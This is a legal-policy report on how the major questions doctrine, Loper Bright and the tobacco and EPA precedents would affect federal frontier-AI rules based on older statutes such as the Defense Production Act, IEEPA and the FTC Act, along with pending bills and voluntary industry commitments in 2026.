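# The major questions doctrine and frontier AI rules based on older federal statutes

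## Why federal AI rules depend on older statutes

The major questions doctrine is a rule of US administrative law that applies when a federal agency claims the power to decide a major question, meaning one of vast economic and political significance. Courts then look for clear authorization from Congress, and a merely plausible reading of broad or vague language is not enough. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to stop a federal plan for shifting power generation away from coal and the cancellation of roughly $430 billion in student debt.

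Rules for the most capable AI systems could face the same obstacle. Congress has not passed a law on the safety of these systems, so an agency that wanted to regulate them now would have to rely on statutes written for other purposes. The usual candidates are the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which gives the President powers over industry for national defense; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers foreign transactions in a declared emergency; and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices.

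A federal agency needs a statute to support an AI rule because it has no powers of its own. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. Lawyers call the law that confers the power the enabling statute. For a rule that binds private companies, an executive order can do little more than tell an agency to use the authority it already has. The president's own power is also limited. In 1952, the Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given President Truman the power to order the seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

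### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. That level changes, and a rule needs a criterion that a company's lawyers can check, so regulators have mostly settled on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set its reporting threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations until the Commerce Department chose another, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's frontier AI law of 2025 also uses 10^26.

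Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold.

A rule based on training compute lets both the developer and the agency know in advance whether it will apply, because a developer has to budget for a training run before starting it. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and a model can also improve through further training or by using more computation on each answer. Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so the agency will want the power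 to change it, and that power also has to come from the enabling statute.

### What Congress has passed

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no binding statute on the safety of frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress that month as searching for consensus while the President still opposed regulation. By late November, the obstacle was partly a fight over which committees would lead, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed a New York Times report.

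The proposals have become more serious since. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Any of the three would give an agency the kind of explicit power that the older statutes may lack. But only the SAFE draft has sponsors from both parties, and most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after passage. All three also have little time left, because bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

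Congress can legislate on AI. On December 3 President Trump signed a permitting law that makes AI data centers and other large computing customers pay the transmission costs assigned to them, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The law gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission 90 days to propose rules. This delegation is very clear because Congress chose the subject, the agency and the deadline. Congress has done nothing comparable for the safety of the models that run in those data centers.

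### The White House Accord

Instead, the federal government has a set of promises. On September 29, 2026, the President and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the President's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

The two-page accord signed by President Trump and six AI companies asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to adopt four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep the model from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the controls work, and an independent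 committee of the board should receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now and that the President called it morally binding. The signatories allowed that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

The accord included no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board oversight is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according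 to the White House statement Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also notes that the schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

A separate voluntary arrangement covers government review of new models. It rests on an executive order of June 2, 2026, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called an important step, according to Fortune (2026). In a September 9 letter to the President, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that the framework was still unpublished and that the government was getting priority access to frontier systems through a confidential process (ARI, 2026). Hashim and colleagues go further. They write that the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, would in effect formalize what the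 administration already does. If that is right, the current arrangement is less voluntary than its label suggests.

The accord needs no enabling statute because companies make its commitments voluntarily. But no agency can fine a signatory under the accord for missing the December deadline, and developers that never signed have no obligations under it. To compel those developers, the government needs a rule that can survive a court challenge.

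### How a rule is challenged

Most challenges to federal rules are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). An agency typically publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and publishes a final version in the Federal Register, after which someone can sue.

Whoever sues must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the rule caused and a court could remedy. A developer that has to file reports or pay for tests will nearly always qualify, and so will a cloud company that has to check its customers' identities. Standing is harder to show for people who object to a rule that doesn't regulate them. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors lacked standing to challenge the government's loosening of rules on an abortion drug they did not prescribe. The likely plaintiffs against an AI rule are therefore the companies it covers and their trade associations.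 Because only one plaintiff is needed, a seventh developer could get a rule struck down even if all six signatories of the accord welcomed it.

An AI rule can also remain open to legal challenge long after it is issued. The general time limit for suing over a rule is six years, but the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that this period begins when the rule first injures the plaintiff. So a company founded in 2034 could challenge an AI rule issued in 2027.

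Under the APA, a court must set aside agency action that is "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations", that violates the Constitution, that skipped a required procedure, or that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means badly reasoned. An agency that loses because it explained its rule poorly or cut short the comment period can fix the problem and issue much the same rule. But a loss under the major questions doctrine means the agency lacked authority, so it cannot reissue the rule until Congress acts or the agency finds a different statute.

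A court can suspend a rule while the case is pending, and because AI changes quickly, that may give the challenger most of what it wants. If the challenger wins, the normal remedy is vacatur, which voids the rule for everyone, including companies that never sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court curbed injunctions that protect people outside a case, but it left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allows vacatur for everyone. Sometimes a court leaves a flawed rule in place while the agency repairs it, though that makes little sense when the agency had no power to issue the rule. Congress has barred APA review in a few areas, including most of export control.

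### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies an advantage in arguments about their own authority. The case concerned what counts as a "stationary source" of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting piece of equipment without a special permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmental groups argued that each piece of equipment was a source. The Court upheld the agency and described a two-step test. A judge should first ask whether Congress had directly settled the question. If it had, the judge should follow Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge should accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

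Chevron deference would have been very useful to an agency applying a 1950 statute to AI, because old statutes almost never mention technology developed after they were passed.

The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats, which the agency estimated could cost up to $710 a day. The fisheries statute allowed the agency to require observers and made the industry pay for them in some fisheries, but it did not address who should pay in this one. Two appeals courts had sided with the agency, relying on *Chevron*. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use independent judgment in deciding whether an agency has stayed within its authority. When a statute is ambiguous, judges must now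 find its best reading instead of deferring to the agency's reading because it is permissible.

Courts can still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive. The Court wrote that a reading may carry particular weight when the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and has held to it since. That will not help much with AI, because any reading that covers frontier models is bound to be recent. Judges also still defer to agencies on facts and policy. A court decides for itself whether an agency has the power to set a compute threshold, but if the agency does, the court will not lightly second-guess its choice of 10^26 over 10^25.

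*Loper Bright* also recognized that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency discretion, and much of the argument over AI rules will probably be about whether and how far it did so. The Court's examples were statutes that expressly leave an agency to define a particular term, tell it to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In such cases, the judge must determine where the delegated authority ends and check that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. This is narrower than *Chevron*, under which silence alone could count as an implied delegation. An agency that can point to express words of delegation has a much stronger case than one relying on a gap in the statute.

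### Three separate questions

A challenge to an agency's authority can raise three different questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose, for example, that in 1960 Congress let a department set "reasonable standards for the safe operation of electronic computers", with fires and electric shocks in mind, and that the department now uses this power to require safety tests for AI models.

One question is whether, under the best reading of the statute, the "safe operation" of a computer includes what the software running on it might help someone do. After *Loper Bright*, the judge decides this without deferring to the department. If the answer is no, the rule is invalid and the court need not consider other questions.

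Under the major questions doctrine, a judge may reject the department's reading of the statute even after finding it sensible, or slightly better than the alternative. If the claimed power is important and unusual enough to raise a major question, the judge will want clear authorization, and the 1960 Congress wrote only in general terms. The doctrine fits awkwardly with *Loper Bright*, which recognizes that Congress can give agencies discretion. The Court lists "reasonable" among the words that do so, but a word that general may not be enough to support a major power. The justices disagree about whether the doctrine is an additional requirement or just a careful way of finding the best reading.

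The nondelegation doctrine comes from the Constitution's grant of lawmaking power to Congress, and it limits how much of that power Congress may hand to the executive. If a new Congress told the department to regulate AI in any way it saw fit, the authorization would be clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, but a challenger could argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. The traditional test is lenient, requiring only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

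A court can review a rule under the major questions doctrine or by ordinary reading of the statute, and the FCC's net neutrality rules were reviewed both ways. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit suspended the rules, partly because it thought they probably decided a major question without clear authorization. In January 2025 a different panel of the same court struck them down based on an ordinary reading of the statute under *Loper Bright*. A court could likewise strike down an AI rule without ruling on the major questions doctrine.

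### Four sample rules

The answers to these questions depend on what a rule requires and of whom, so this report uses four specific rules as examples. Two have precedents in the Biden administration's 2023 order, and two resemble bills now before Congress.

The reporting rule requires developers above a compute threshold to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, proposed a version in September 2024 under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

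The cloud identification rule would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large model. BIS proposed it in January 2024 under IEEPA and relied on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. President Biden cited that emergency in a notice to Congress that the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *House Document 118-75* (2023). BIS had finalized neither proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

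The safety-practice rule requires every frontier developer to follow specified testing and security practices. It most closely resembles the SAFE AI Act, which, according to Hashim and colleagues, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government.

Under the sample licensing rule, nobody may train or release a frontier model without government approval. The MONITOR Act would require such approval for releases through new legislation, whereas the licensing rule also covers training and would have to be authorized by an existing statute.

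## FDA v. Brown & Williamson: when Congress has already acted on the subject

Challengers to any of the sample AI rules will probably cite *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), an early case in the line that became the major questions doctrine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had regulated cigarettes under a 1938 statute that does not mention them. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the agency could not regulate tobacco products sold without health claims. The majority relied mostly on what Congress had done about tobacco since 1938, so the threat to an AI rule depends largely on how closely Congress's record on AI resembles its record on tobacco.

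### The FDA's claim

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA regulate "drugs" and "devices", and both terms include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug because it sustains addiction, alters mood and controls weight, and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The manufacturers no longer advertised these effects, but the agency argued that the companies still intended them, because the effects were widely known, most smokers wanted them, and company documents showed that the makers had designed cigarettes to provide active doses of nicotine.

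The rule targeted underage smoking. It banned sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the identification of buyers under 27, ended free samples and restricted advertising. Adults could still buy cigarettes, but the FDA told the Court that it could ban them entirely if it found no reasonable assurance of their safety. The majority counted the breadth of that claim against the agency.

### Why the 1938 act seemed to require a ban

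Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that a product could be "intended" to affect the body even if its maker made no health claims. The FDA still lost, because cigarettes did not fit the rest of the statute. Any product the FDA regulates and leaves on the market must be safe for its intended use, but the agency had found that tobacco was unsafe and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year.

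O'Connor reasoned from that finding that if cigarettes were devices, the act would require the FDA to take them off the market. The act prohibits the sale of a device that is dangerous to health when people use it as the label suggests. It also makes the FDA sort devices into three classes and put those whose risks it cannot otherwise control in Class III. Class III devices need approval before sale, which the FDA cannot give without a reasonable assurance of safety. By the agency's own findings, cigarettes could never meet that standard. But Congress had plainly decided to keep them on the market. Its tobacco laws regulated labels and advertising, and set out a policy of protecting commerce while informing consumers of the risks.

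The FDA had tried to avoid this result by arguing that cigarettes were "safe" in the sense that a ban would be more dangerous than regulated sales, because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal or turn to a black market. The majority replied that the act requires the FDA to weigh a product's benefits to its users against its risks to them. Some cancer drugs are poisonous, but they help certain patients more than they harm them. The FDA could find no such benefit in cigarettes, and its argument required it to treat continued smoking by adults as good for public health, even though the rule was written to reduce smoking.

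### What Congress had done about tobacco

From 1914 onward, the FDA and its predecessor had maintained that they had no power over tobacco sold without health claims. A deputy commissioner testified to this in 1965. In 1972 the commissioner told Congress that regulating cigarettes was a matter for Congress, and in 1977 and 1980 the agency rejected petitions to regulate them.

Congress knew of these statements when it passed six statutes on smoking and health between 1965 and 1992. Among other things, the statutes required warnings on packages, banned broadcast advertising and pushed the states to prohibit sales to minors. Congress also barred federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on cigarette packages, although labeling is a central part of the FDA's work. When other agencies became interested in tobacco, Congress stepped in. It replaced a warning rule that the Federal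 Trade Commission (FTC) had issued in 1964 with its own warning. After a district court held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes as hazardous substances, Congress took that power away in 1976.

O'Connor concluded that Congress had ratified the FDA's denials of jurisdiction over tobacco and built a separate scheme that left the agency no role. She relied on the principle that a later law on a specific subject can narrow the meaning of an earlier, broader one, even if Congress never amended the earlier text.

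### The "extraordinary cases" remark

The majority turned to the importance of the question only at the end of its opinion. *Chevron* was still the law, but O'Connor wrote that in "extraordinary cases" a court may have "reason to hesitate" before treating an ambiguity as an implied delegation to the agency. She cited a 1986 article by Justice Breyer, who was dissenting, in which he had written that Congress is more likely to have answered major questions itself and left minor ones to the agencies. LSU Law's *Reading a case closely* points out the irony in its notes for students.

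O'Connor also cited *MCI v. AT&T* (1994). The Federal Communications Commission had relied on its power to "modify" requirements when it made rate filing optional for long-distance carriers that the statute obliged to file. The Court thought it unlikely that Congress would give the agency so large a decision through such a modest word. O'Connor wrote that tobacco was a stronger case because Congress could not have meant to delegate a decision of such significance "in so cryptic a fashion".

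The majority had already found that Congress had answered the question. The remark confirmed a conclusion that rested on the statutes, and it did not require the clear authorization that later decisions would. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, a California Law Review article, explains that courts first understood the doctrine as a limit on deference and now more often treat it as a clear-statement rule, under which they will not read a statute to have a certain effect unless its text says so plainly. *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, so a challenger today would cite the passage for the broader idea that Congress does not hide large powers in vague text.

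Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, by 307 votes to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate. It also forbade the agency to ban cigarettes outright, which suggests that O'Connor was right about what Congress would not accept. Even so, the FDA had no authority to regulate tobacco for the nine years between the Court's decision and the new statute.

### Breyer's dissent

Breyer, joined by Justices Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg, started from the text. Nicotine binds to receptors in the brain and changes how people feel, and both the manufacturers and their customers wanted that effect. The majority did not deny that cigarettes fell within the literal definition, or that the act's basic purpose was to protect public health. The definition was deliberately broad. The FDA drafted it in the 1930s with slimming products in mind and told Congress that the wording was inclusive.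 Breyer argued that when Congress delegates in broad terms, it has to expect applications that it did not foresee.

The companies had warned that a literal reading would turn air conditioners and thermal pajamas into medical devices. Breyer found a limit in the statute itself, which distinguishes drugs from devices by whether they work through chemical action in the body, a test that nicotine meets and pajamas fail.

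Breyer thought that if the act required the FDA to ban dangerous devices, the natural conclusion was that the FDA had jurisdiction over cigarettes and must ban them, not that it lacked jurisdiction. He did not read the act as requiring a ban, since the section on banned devices says that the agency "may" start proceedings. He offered a hypothetical in which unregulated smoking kills four people in every 1,000, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban kills two because smokers turn to the black market. On the majority's reading, the FDA could ban cigarettes or do nothing, but it could not regulate them, even though regulation would save the most lives. Breyer called such a statute perverse and saw no sign that Congress had written one.

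The later tobacco laws did not persuade Breyer either, because they were equally consistent with a Congress that wanted to leave the FDA's authority as it was. Congress had addressed the question in a statute only once, in 1997, when it declared that the new law should not affect whether the FDA had power over tobacco. Breyer wrote that "a legislative atmosphere is not a law" unless Congress embodies it in statutory words. In its long history of denying that it had this authority, the FDA had mostly said that it could not prove the manufacturers' intent, and in the 1990s it obtained the documents that proved it.

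Breyer also answered the argument that elected legislators should make decisions of this size. He replied that the president is elected too, and that voters would be sure to notice a decision as conspicuous as regulating cigarettes. His reply has some force for AI, since a licensing rule would get wide press coverage. But it now carries less weight at the Supreme Court, because the later major questions cases treat political importance as a reason to look for Congress's approval.

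### Has any agency disclaimed power over AI?

An AI case would resemble the tobacco case only if an agency had repeatedly told Congress, over a long period, that it could not regulate AI models. Several agencies have taken the opposite position. In April 2023 the FTC and three other federal bodies announced that their existing powers covered automated systems, and BIS relied on the DPA to propose its reporting rule. The BIS project ended along with President Biden's order, but dropping a policy is different from telling Congress that the agency lacks the power.

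At an oversight hearing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson described the agency as a law enforcer and not a "general economic regulator", according to *FTC Oversight Hearing*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. He also said that the FTC's main statute was not ideally suited to the modern data economy, and urged Congress to pass a national privacy law. A developer challenging an FTC safety-practice rule would certainly cite these remarks. But a remark about the agency's general role is much weaker evidence than the FDA's testimony that it lacked authority over tobacco specifically.

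The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems, which applies the law on deceptive practices to chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* explains the theory that developers implicitly promise unbiased answers, so the agency can sue a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to give biased ones. The theory doesn't cover a company that makes no such promise, express or implied. Before 1996, the FDA tied its authority over cigarettes to manufacturers' claims in much the same way. If the FTC began to require safety tests from developers that had promised nothing, a court could see a break with the agency's past similar to the FDA's in 1996.

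An agency that hopes to regulate frontier models later should therefore be careful about what its officials tell Congress now. The FDA's change of position on tobacco hurt its case because Congress had relied on the earlier position when it wrote laws. The majority did not object to the change itself.

### Would an old statute force an absurd result?

The 1938 act caused trouble because its mandatory provisions gave the FDA duties that led to a ban once a product counted as a device. The statutes an agency would most likely use for AI leave more discretion. IEEPA allows the President to restrict foreign transactions but does not require it. An industrial survey under the DPA only collects information. The FTC cannot call a practice unfair unless the harm outweighs the benefits, so it must consider what consumers would lose.

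The danger is greater with a statute that requires proof of safety. Suppose the imaginary 1960 computer law had prohibited the sale of any computer not shown to be safe in all its uses. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in all its uses, which range from tax returns to chemistry. An agency that applied the law to frontier models would therefore have to ban them all. If it let them stay on sale with some testing, it would repeat the FDA's mistake. Congress has never passed a law declaring that AI models must stay on the market, as its tobacco laws in effect did for cigarettes, but a court could still doubt that Congress had banned a whole industry by accident.

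None of the four sample rules requires such a ban. This matters because in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court distinguished the tobacco case partly on the ground that regulating greenhouse gases from cars would not lead to a ban. The licensing rule comes closest, since it forbids every frontier model until the government approves it.

Another difference favors the agencies. Tobacco was already a huge industry in 1938, and O'Connor found it very unlikely that Congress would have covered it without discussion. The Congress that passed the DPA in 1950 could not have discussed frontier models, so its silence is weak evidence of whether the statute's words cover them. Breyer's point about broad delegations and unforeseen uses also applies more strongly to these models than to cigarettes.

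### Has Congress built a separate scheme for AI?

Congress has passed several laws about AI, but even taken together, they do not resemble the tobacco statutes. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, enacted as part of an annual defense authorization act, coordinates federal research and directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Other defense authorization acts deal mainly with the government's own use and study of AI. The act for fiscal 2019 created a national security commission on AI, and the one for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence.

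The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 binds private companies. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal requirement. The law covers one harmful use of AI and does not regulate how developers train or test models.

The word "voluntary" gives challengers a fairly weak argument. They could say that Congress considered the risks of AI in 2020 and chose guidance over regulation, so no agency may make safety practices compulsory. They could add that Congress knew how to write binding rules if it wanted them, as it did for intimate images. But Congress went much further on tobacco. In 1965 it prohibited additional health statements on cigarette packages, whereas for AI it told one agency to write voluntary guidance, which does not prohibit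 other agencies from issuing rules. The word "voluntary" would matter more if an agency tried to enforce the framework itself, because that would contradict what Congress asked for.

Congress's intent is even harder to infer from the fight over state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That vote, by one chamber on one part of a budget bill, concerned state power and did not change federal agencies' authority. Even so, an agency could argue that the Senate had refused to leave AI unregulated, while a challenger could argue that it had left the subject to the states.

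### How much failed bills prove

Challengers would also point to bills that Congress has not passed. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Several would create powers that an agency might claim it already has. In 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that developers of the most advanced systems go through an Energy Department testing program before deployment.

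In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would require audits of the leading AI developers twice a year and override state AI laws for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft reported in September went further on safety. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop unsafe releases, but would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

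The inference from such proposals is that agencies lack these powers, since otherwise nobody would need a bill to create them, and that an agency should not be able to take by regulation what its supporters could not win in Congress. The Supreme Court has sometimes found meaning in failed bills. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), it upheld the IRS's decision to deny tax exemptions to racially discriminatory schools, partly because Congress knew about the policy and had not passed any of at least 13 bills to overturn it. O'Connor cited that case in support of her point that Congress had been fully aware of the FDA's position. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar climate programs against the agency.

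There are also well-established arguments against inferring much from congressional inaction. Even the tobacco majority wrote that it relied on the laws Congress had passed rather than on Congress's failure to act. Breyer pointed out that bills to deny the FDA power over tobacco had also failed, so the record showed only that neither side had the votes. He cited *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), in which the Court upheld federal regulation of cable television even though the agency had asked Congress for legislation and not received it. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV* (1990), the Court explained that inaction usually supports several equally reasonable conclusions, including that members thought existing law was already sufficient.

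Breyer had the better of this argument, as the AI bills show. The tobacco bills would have added "smoking products" to the FDA's own statute, so their rejection was at least relevant to what that statute covered. The leading AI bills of 2026 would set up a new regulator, and a member could oppose that while believing that BIS can already collect reports under the DPA. Neither chamber has voted these bills down. They have stalled for reasons that have little to do with the reach of older statutes. In September, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers were about to leave Washington until after the November election, that the House Speaker was urging the labs to regulate themselves, and that the Democratic leader was calling for immediate legislation. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that the Republican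 leader in the Senate favored guardrails for frontier models while the President saw no role for Congress. A bill can fail under those conditions even if most members support it.

Still, after *West Virginia* an agency cannot assume that a court will ignore the failed bills. They would hurt the licensing rule most, because the MONITOR Act and the September draft both included a power to block models. The reporting rule is easier to defend because an older practice of industrial surveys supports it.

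The tobacco case may become more relevant if Congress passes a frontier AI law. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes that bill as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight. Any such framework would be a later and more specific statute, the kind that O'Connor used to narrow the 1938 act, so a weak one could leave agencies with less power than they have now. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would write existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Developers could then argue that Congress had settled on those programs and excluded anything stricter. Drafters can guard against this with a clause like the one from 1997, stating that the new law does not affect whatever authority agencies already have. The clause would preserve the older powers,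 but it would not prove that they cover AI.

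## West Virginia v. EPA: what makes a question major

The remark about "extraordinary cases" was a small part of the tobacco opinion, but twenty-two years later the Supreme Court turned it into a test in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). This was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine", and lower courts still start from it when they decide whether a question is major. The Court held 6–3 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not cap carbon emissions from existing power plants at levels that would force a national shift away from coal.

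### Cleaner plants or less coal

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act dates from 1970 and lets EPA limit pollution from power plants and other fixed sources. To set a limit, EPA must identify the "best system of emission reduction" that it finds "adequately demonstrated", taking into account cost, energy needs and side effects on health and the environment. It then works out how low emissions would be if plants used that system, and that level becomes the limit.

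Subsection 111(d) lets EPA regulate existing plants, but only for pollutants that the act's two other main programs for fixed sources don't cover. By 2015 EPA had used it for just four pollutants from five kinds of source. The "best system" was typically something an operator could install on site, such as a filter for acid mist at a sulfuric acid plant or a flare to burn off gas from a landfill.

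The Clean Power Plan of 2015 applied the subsection to carbon dioxide. One part of its "best system" was the conventional step of burning coal more efficiently, but coal plants were already close to their best efficiency, so this would have cut emissions only slightly. Most of the reductions were to come from what EPA called generation shifting, which meant moving electricity production from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar. A coal company could run its plants less, build or invest in cleaner ones, or buy credits from producers with lower emissions under a cap-and-trade system.

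Generation shifting changes how EPA calculates a limit. Suppose a coal plant emits 1,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the best equipment would cut that to 960. Under the older approach, the limit is 960, and EPA can require nothing more once the plant meets it. If the "system" includes replacing coal with other sources, the limit depends on how much replacement EPA thinks is reasonable. EPA chose an amount that would reduce coal's share of US electricity from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. No existing coal plant could have met the resulting limits by improving its equipment, and the limits were stricter than those for new plants.

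The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, the Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and in January 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the repeal. The Biden administration then said it would write a new rule instead of reviving the plan. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, because the government still defended its power to require generation shifting.

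### The majority's two steps

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, described a two-step inquiry. A court first asks whether the case is extraordinary, given the "history and the breadth" of the authority the agency claims and its "economic and political significance". If it is, the agency must show clear authorization from Congress. If not, the court reads the statute in the ordinary way. Roberts pointed to several signs that the Clean Power Plan raised a major question, but he did not say how to weigh them.

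EPA's own modeling predicted that the plan would impose billions of dollars in compliance costs, close dozens of coal plants and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, projected that it would reduce GDP by at least $1 trillion by 2040. Roberts gave these figures in his account of the facts, but his legal analysis focused on the kind of decision EPA was making. The agency would decide how much coal power the country should have and how high energy prices could go before they became unreasonable. He thought Congress would have kept such tradeoffs for itself.

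Roberts also found that the power was new, because EPA had always based its Section 111 limits on making individual sources run more cleanly. He cited a 1941 decision for the principle that officials probably lack a power if they would be alert to it but have never used it. The new reading would also change EPA's role from checking each plant's performance to choosing the national energy mix. Roberts added that under this reading EPA might go further and make coal plants stop producing power altogether.

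EPA had found this power in a gap-filling provision that a senator had called "obscure" and "never-used" in 1987. Roberts thought it was the last place anyone would look for authority over the power grid. He also didn't think EPA was the obvious agency to have that authority. EPA had admitted in a budget request that projecting trends in electricity transmission and storage required expertise that its rules had not traditionally needed. Roberts compared the plan to the Department of Homeland Security making trade policy because doing so might reduce illegal immigration.

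Finally, Congress had repeatedly considered and declined to enact similar measures, including cap-and-trade bills for carbon, two of them in 2009, and proposals for a carbon tax. Roberts wrote that the Court could not ignore how conveniently EPA's new reading produced much the same result as those measures.

Once Roberts had found a major question, he held that EPA's textual argument was not enough. The government argued that cap-and-trade fits the dictionary definition of a "system". Roberts replied that almost anything does, and that the word without its context is "an empty vessel". The act's acid rain program does describe cap-and-trade as a system, but Congress set that program's cap itself and let companies trade to meet it, whereas EPA would set the cap under Section 111. The Court left open whether EPA could ever use measures that go beyond individual plants.

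### Where the signs came from

Roberts took these signs from earlier decisions, some of which had used them for other purposes. The idea that Congress does not authorize a fundamental change to a regulatory scheme through a modest word like "modify" came from *MCI v. AT&T*, the 1994 case on telephone rates.

His point about obscure provisions comes from *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Industry groups wanted EPA to consider costs when it set national air quality standards, and they argued that phrases such as "adequate margin of safety" gave it that power. Justice Scalia answered that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". This reasoning favored EPA, which had argued that it could not consider costs.

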